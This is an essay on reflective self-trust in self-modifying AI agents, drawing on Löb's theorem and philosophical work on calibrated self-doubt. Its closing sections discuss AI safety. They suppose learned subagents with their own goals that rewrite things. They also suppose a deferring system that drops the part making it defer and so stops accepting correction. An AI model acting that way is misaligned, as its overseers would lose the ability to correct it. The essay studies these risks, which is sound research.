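Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* imagines minds with an even worse starting point: they expect that whatever has happened often is less likely to happen again. Asked why they keep a principle that has always failed them, they answer that it has never worked before, which is an excellent reason by their own standards. Yudkowsky nevertheless concludes that a mind can judge its reasoning only with the reasoning it has. It can use all of that reasoning, including what it has learned about how brains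 work and go wrong, and exempt no principle from criticism. Such an examination can shake a mind's trust in itself, so passing it means more than the approval of a program that would have approved anything. Passing is still no guarantee, because the imagined minds would also pass by their own standards.

### Doubt with and without evidence

An agent may sometimes be right to fail the test, and a demand that forbade justified doubt would be a bad one. Suppose the register agent finds a note from its engineers warning that the machine may store one more than the number written. If the note has a 10 per cent chance of being right, writing 6 and 2 has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −82. The agent should leave the registers alone until someone has checked the hardware.

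A proof-based agent cannot have this doubt. Its hardware axiom is fixed, so it can still prove that 6 and 2 will work, and it acts. Adding the note's claim to its axioms would make matters worse, because its theory would become inconsistent and license every action. So the agent can neither trust nor doubt itself when it should.

Philosophers have studied how reasonable self-doubt differs from unreasonable self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot who recalculates her fuel in flight and concludes that she has more than enough to reach an airport 50 miles further than she had planned. Then she notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a shortage of oxygen can impair people's judgment before they are aware of it. Her altitude gives her a reason to doubt her arithmetic, even though it is not evidence about the fuel. A colleague on the ground who did the same calculation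 from the same readings would have no such reason. A normal reading from an oxygen sensor on her finger could remove the doubt.

The agent that moved down from PA+2 also lost trust in its own reasoning, but it had no evidence comparable to the altimeter reading. Pilots make more mistakes at high altitude, so the reading is evidence of a mistake. The agent discovered that it couldn't prove its own theory sound. No sound theory of this kind can prove its own soundness, but every inconsistent one can, so the discovery is, if anything, slight evidence for soundness. Suppose an observer is 99 per cent sure that a theory is sound, and thinks that an unsound one would have a one-in-ten chance of proving its own soundness in a long search. If the search finds no such proof, the observer's confidence should rise to about 99.1 per cent.

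No instrument would relieve the agent's doubt, which came back after the first demotion and would have come back however reliable the theory was. Retreating to PA+1 did reduce one risk, since PA+1 has fewer axioms that could be false. Dropping the axioms that PA+2 adds would have been sensible if the agent had found a misprint among them, but it had not.

An agent made by humans has some general evidence that its program may be flawed. Halbach points out that logicians have made serious mistakes even in writing down the rules of logic. But doubt should depend on the quality of the evidence, since an agent that gave up its program on anyone's say-so would be easy to disable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a trusted friend's warning that one has swallowed a hallucinogen with the same warning from a smirking practical joker.

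Calibrated self-doubt is surprisingly hard to state without contradiction. Roy Sorensen calls a person an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it and it is false, or doesn't believe it and it is true. A consistent person who knows what she believes cannot think that she is an anti-expert. If she believes the claim, she would also have to believe that it is false. Similarly, someone who is more than 99 per cent sure of a claim, and knows that she is, cannot also think there is a 5 per cent chance that she is confidently wrong about it, because that would mean a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false. She can lower her confidence, but then it is unclear what reason she had for lowering it.

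One solution is to compare oneself with a standard. David Christensen discusses the principle that one should believe a claim to degree x, given that a maximally rational person in one's situation would do so. The pilot can be 99 per cent sure that she has enough fuel, realise that an ideal reasoner who had also seen the altimeter would be only 80 per cent sure, and move to 80. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they belong to different reasoners. An artificial agent might use the program its makers meant to write as the standard, and treat evidence of their mistakes as evidence of how far its own program departs from the intended one.

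Even an ideal reasoner may not trust herself completely. Adam Elga points out that she might be unsure that she is ideal, since she needs evidence for this as for other facts about the world. If she then averages the opinions of everyone who might be the ideal reasoner, she will move away from her own opinion, which was the right one. Elga proposes that she instead defer to what the ideal reasoner would think if she knew that she was ideal. His example is still a reason not to treat complete self-trust as a mark of rationality. A more defensible demand is that an agent's trust in its program match the evidence about how well the program works, and not fall merely because the program cannot prove itself sound.

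### Whether real agents need a solution

The case for a theory of reflective trust is that small risks add up over many rewrites, though builders of actual systems might accept the earlier arguments and still have no use for one. To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals through a billion independent rewrites, a program can take a risk of only about one in a hundred billion at each. Formal proof might get the risk that low, but ordinary judgment and testing would leave it far higher.

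One objection comes from program verification, the part of computer science that proves facts about software. No method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but a self-modifying program can restrict itself to rewrites it can check. For example, it could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of classes and list every possible move between them, even if the list also includes some impossible ones. It could then check by exhaustive search that no path leads to disaster. Similar techniques work on fairly complex software, and none requires a program to prove its own logic sound.

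This works for a rewrite whose behaviour the program can follow in enough detail, but it is harder to see how it would work for one that will invent new methods and use them to design further rewrites. To approve such a successor, the program has to trust proofs that nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem applies again to that trust. So the disagreement is partly about how ambitious the rewrites will be, and a builder who settles for modest ones can avoid much of the problem.

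Another way to avoid the demand is to keep a fixed top level. The system's learning procedure stays as its designers wrote it, while what it learns may change without limit. The system never has to approve a new version of the procedure, and the designers can trust the procedure from outside the system, as an observer reasoning in T+1 trusts T. However, what the system learns may come to include agents with their own goals and their own interest in rewriting things. The designers would have to rule this out, and a theorem about the result of unlimited learning wouldn't be enough, because such an agent could act long before the system reached that result.

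Human judgment could also replace self-approval. A commenter on Arbital's page distinguishes two ways to get a goal, a prior or a decision theory right. Designers can work out the correct version and build it in, or they can build a system that treats its current version as provisional and adopts whatever people would endorse on reflection. The commenter prefers the second, because building a system that defers to people about values already requires the same techniques.

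The reply was that deferring to people hides the problem inside the system's model of them. A builder who has never heard of Pascal's mugging might train a system to predict what people would approve of. The simplest rule that fits the training examples may be something like maximising expected total welfare. The system would behave well until it was powerful enough to meet strange cases, and then it would pay the mugger, which people would not do. The first commenter was unpersuaded, and said that deference looked just as good for existing machine learning systems as for more advanced ones. The two disagreed about whether other safeguards would catch such a failure in time.

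Deference changes what reflective trust would have to cover. A system that defers must be ready to give up its goal, prior or decision theory when people tell it to, so it should not trust those parts unconditionally. But it must keep the part that makes it defer. If the system examined that part and found no justification for it, it might replace that part, and would then no longer change the others when told to.
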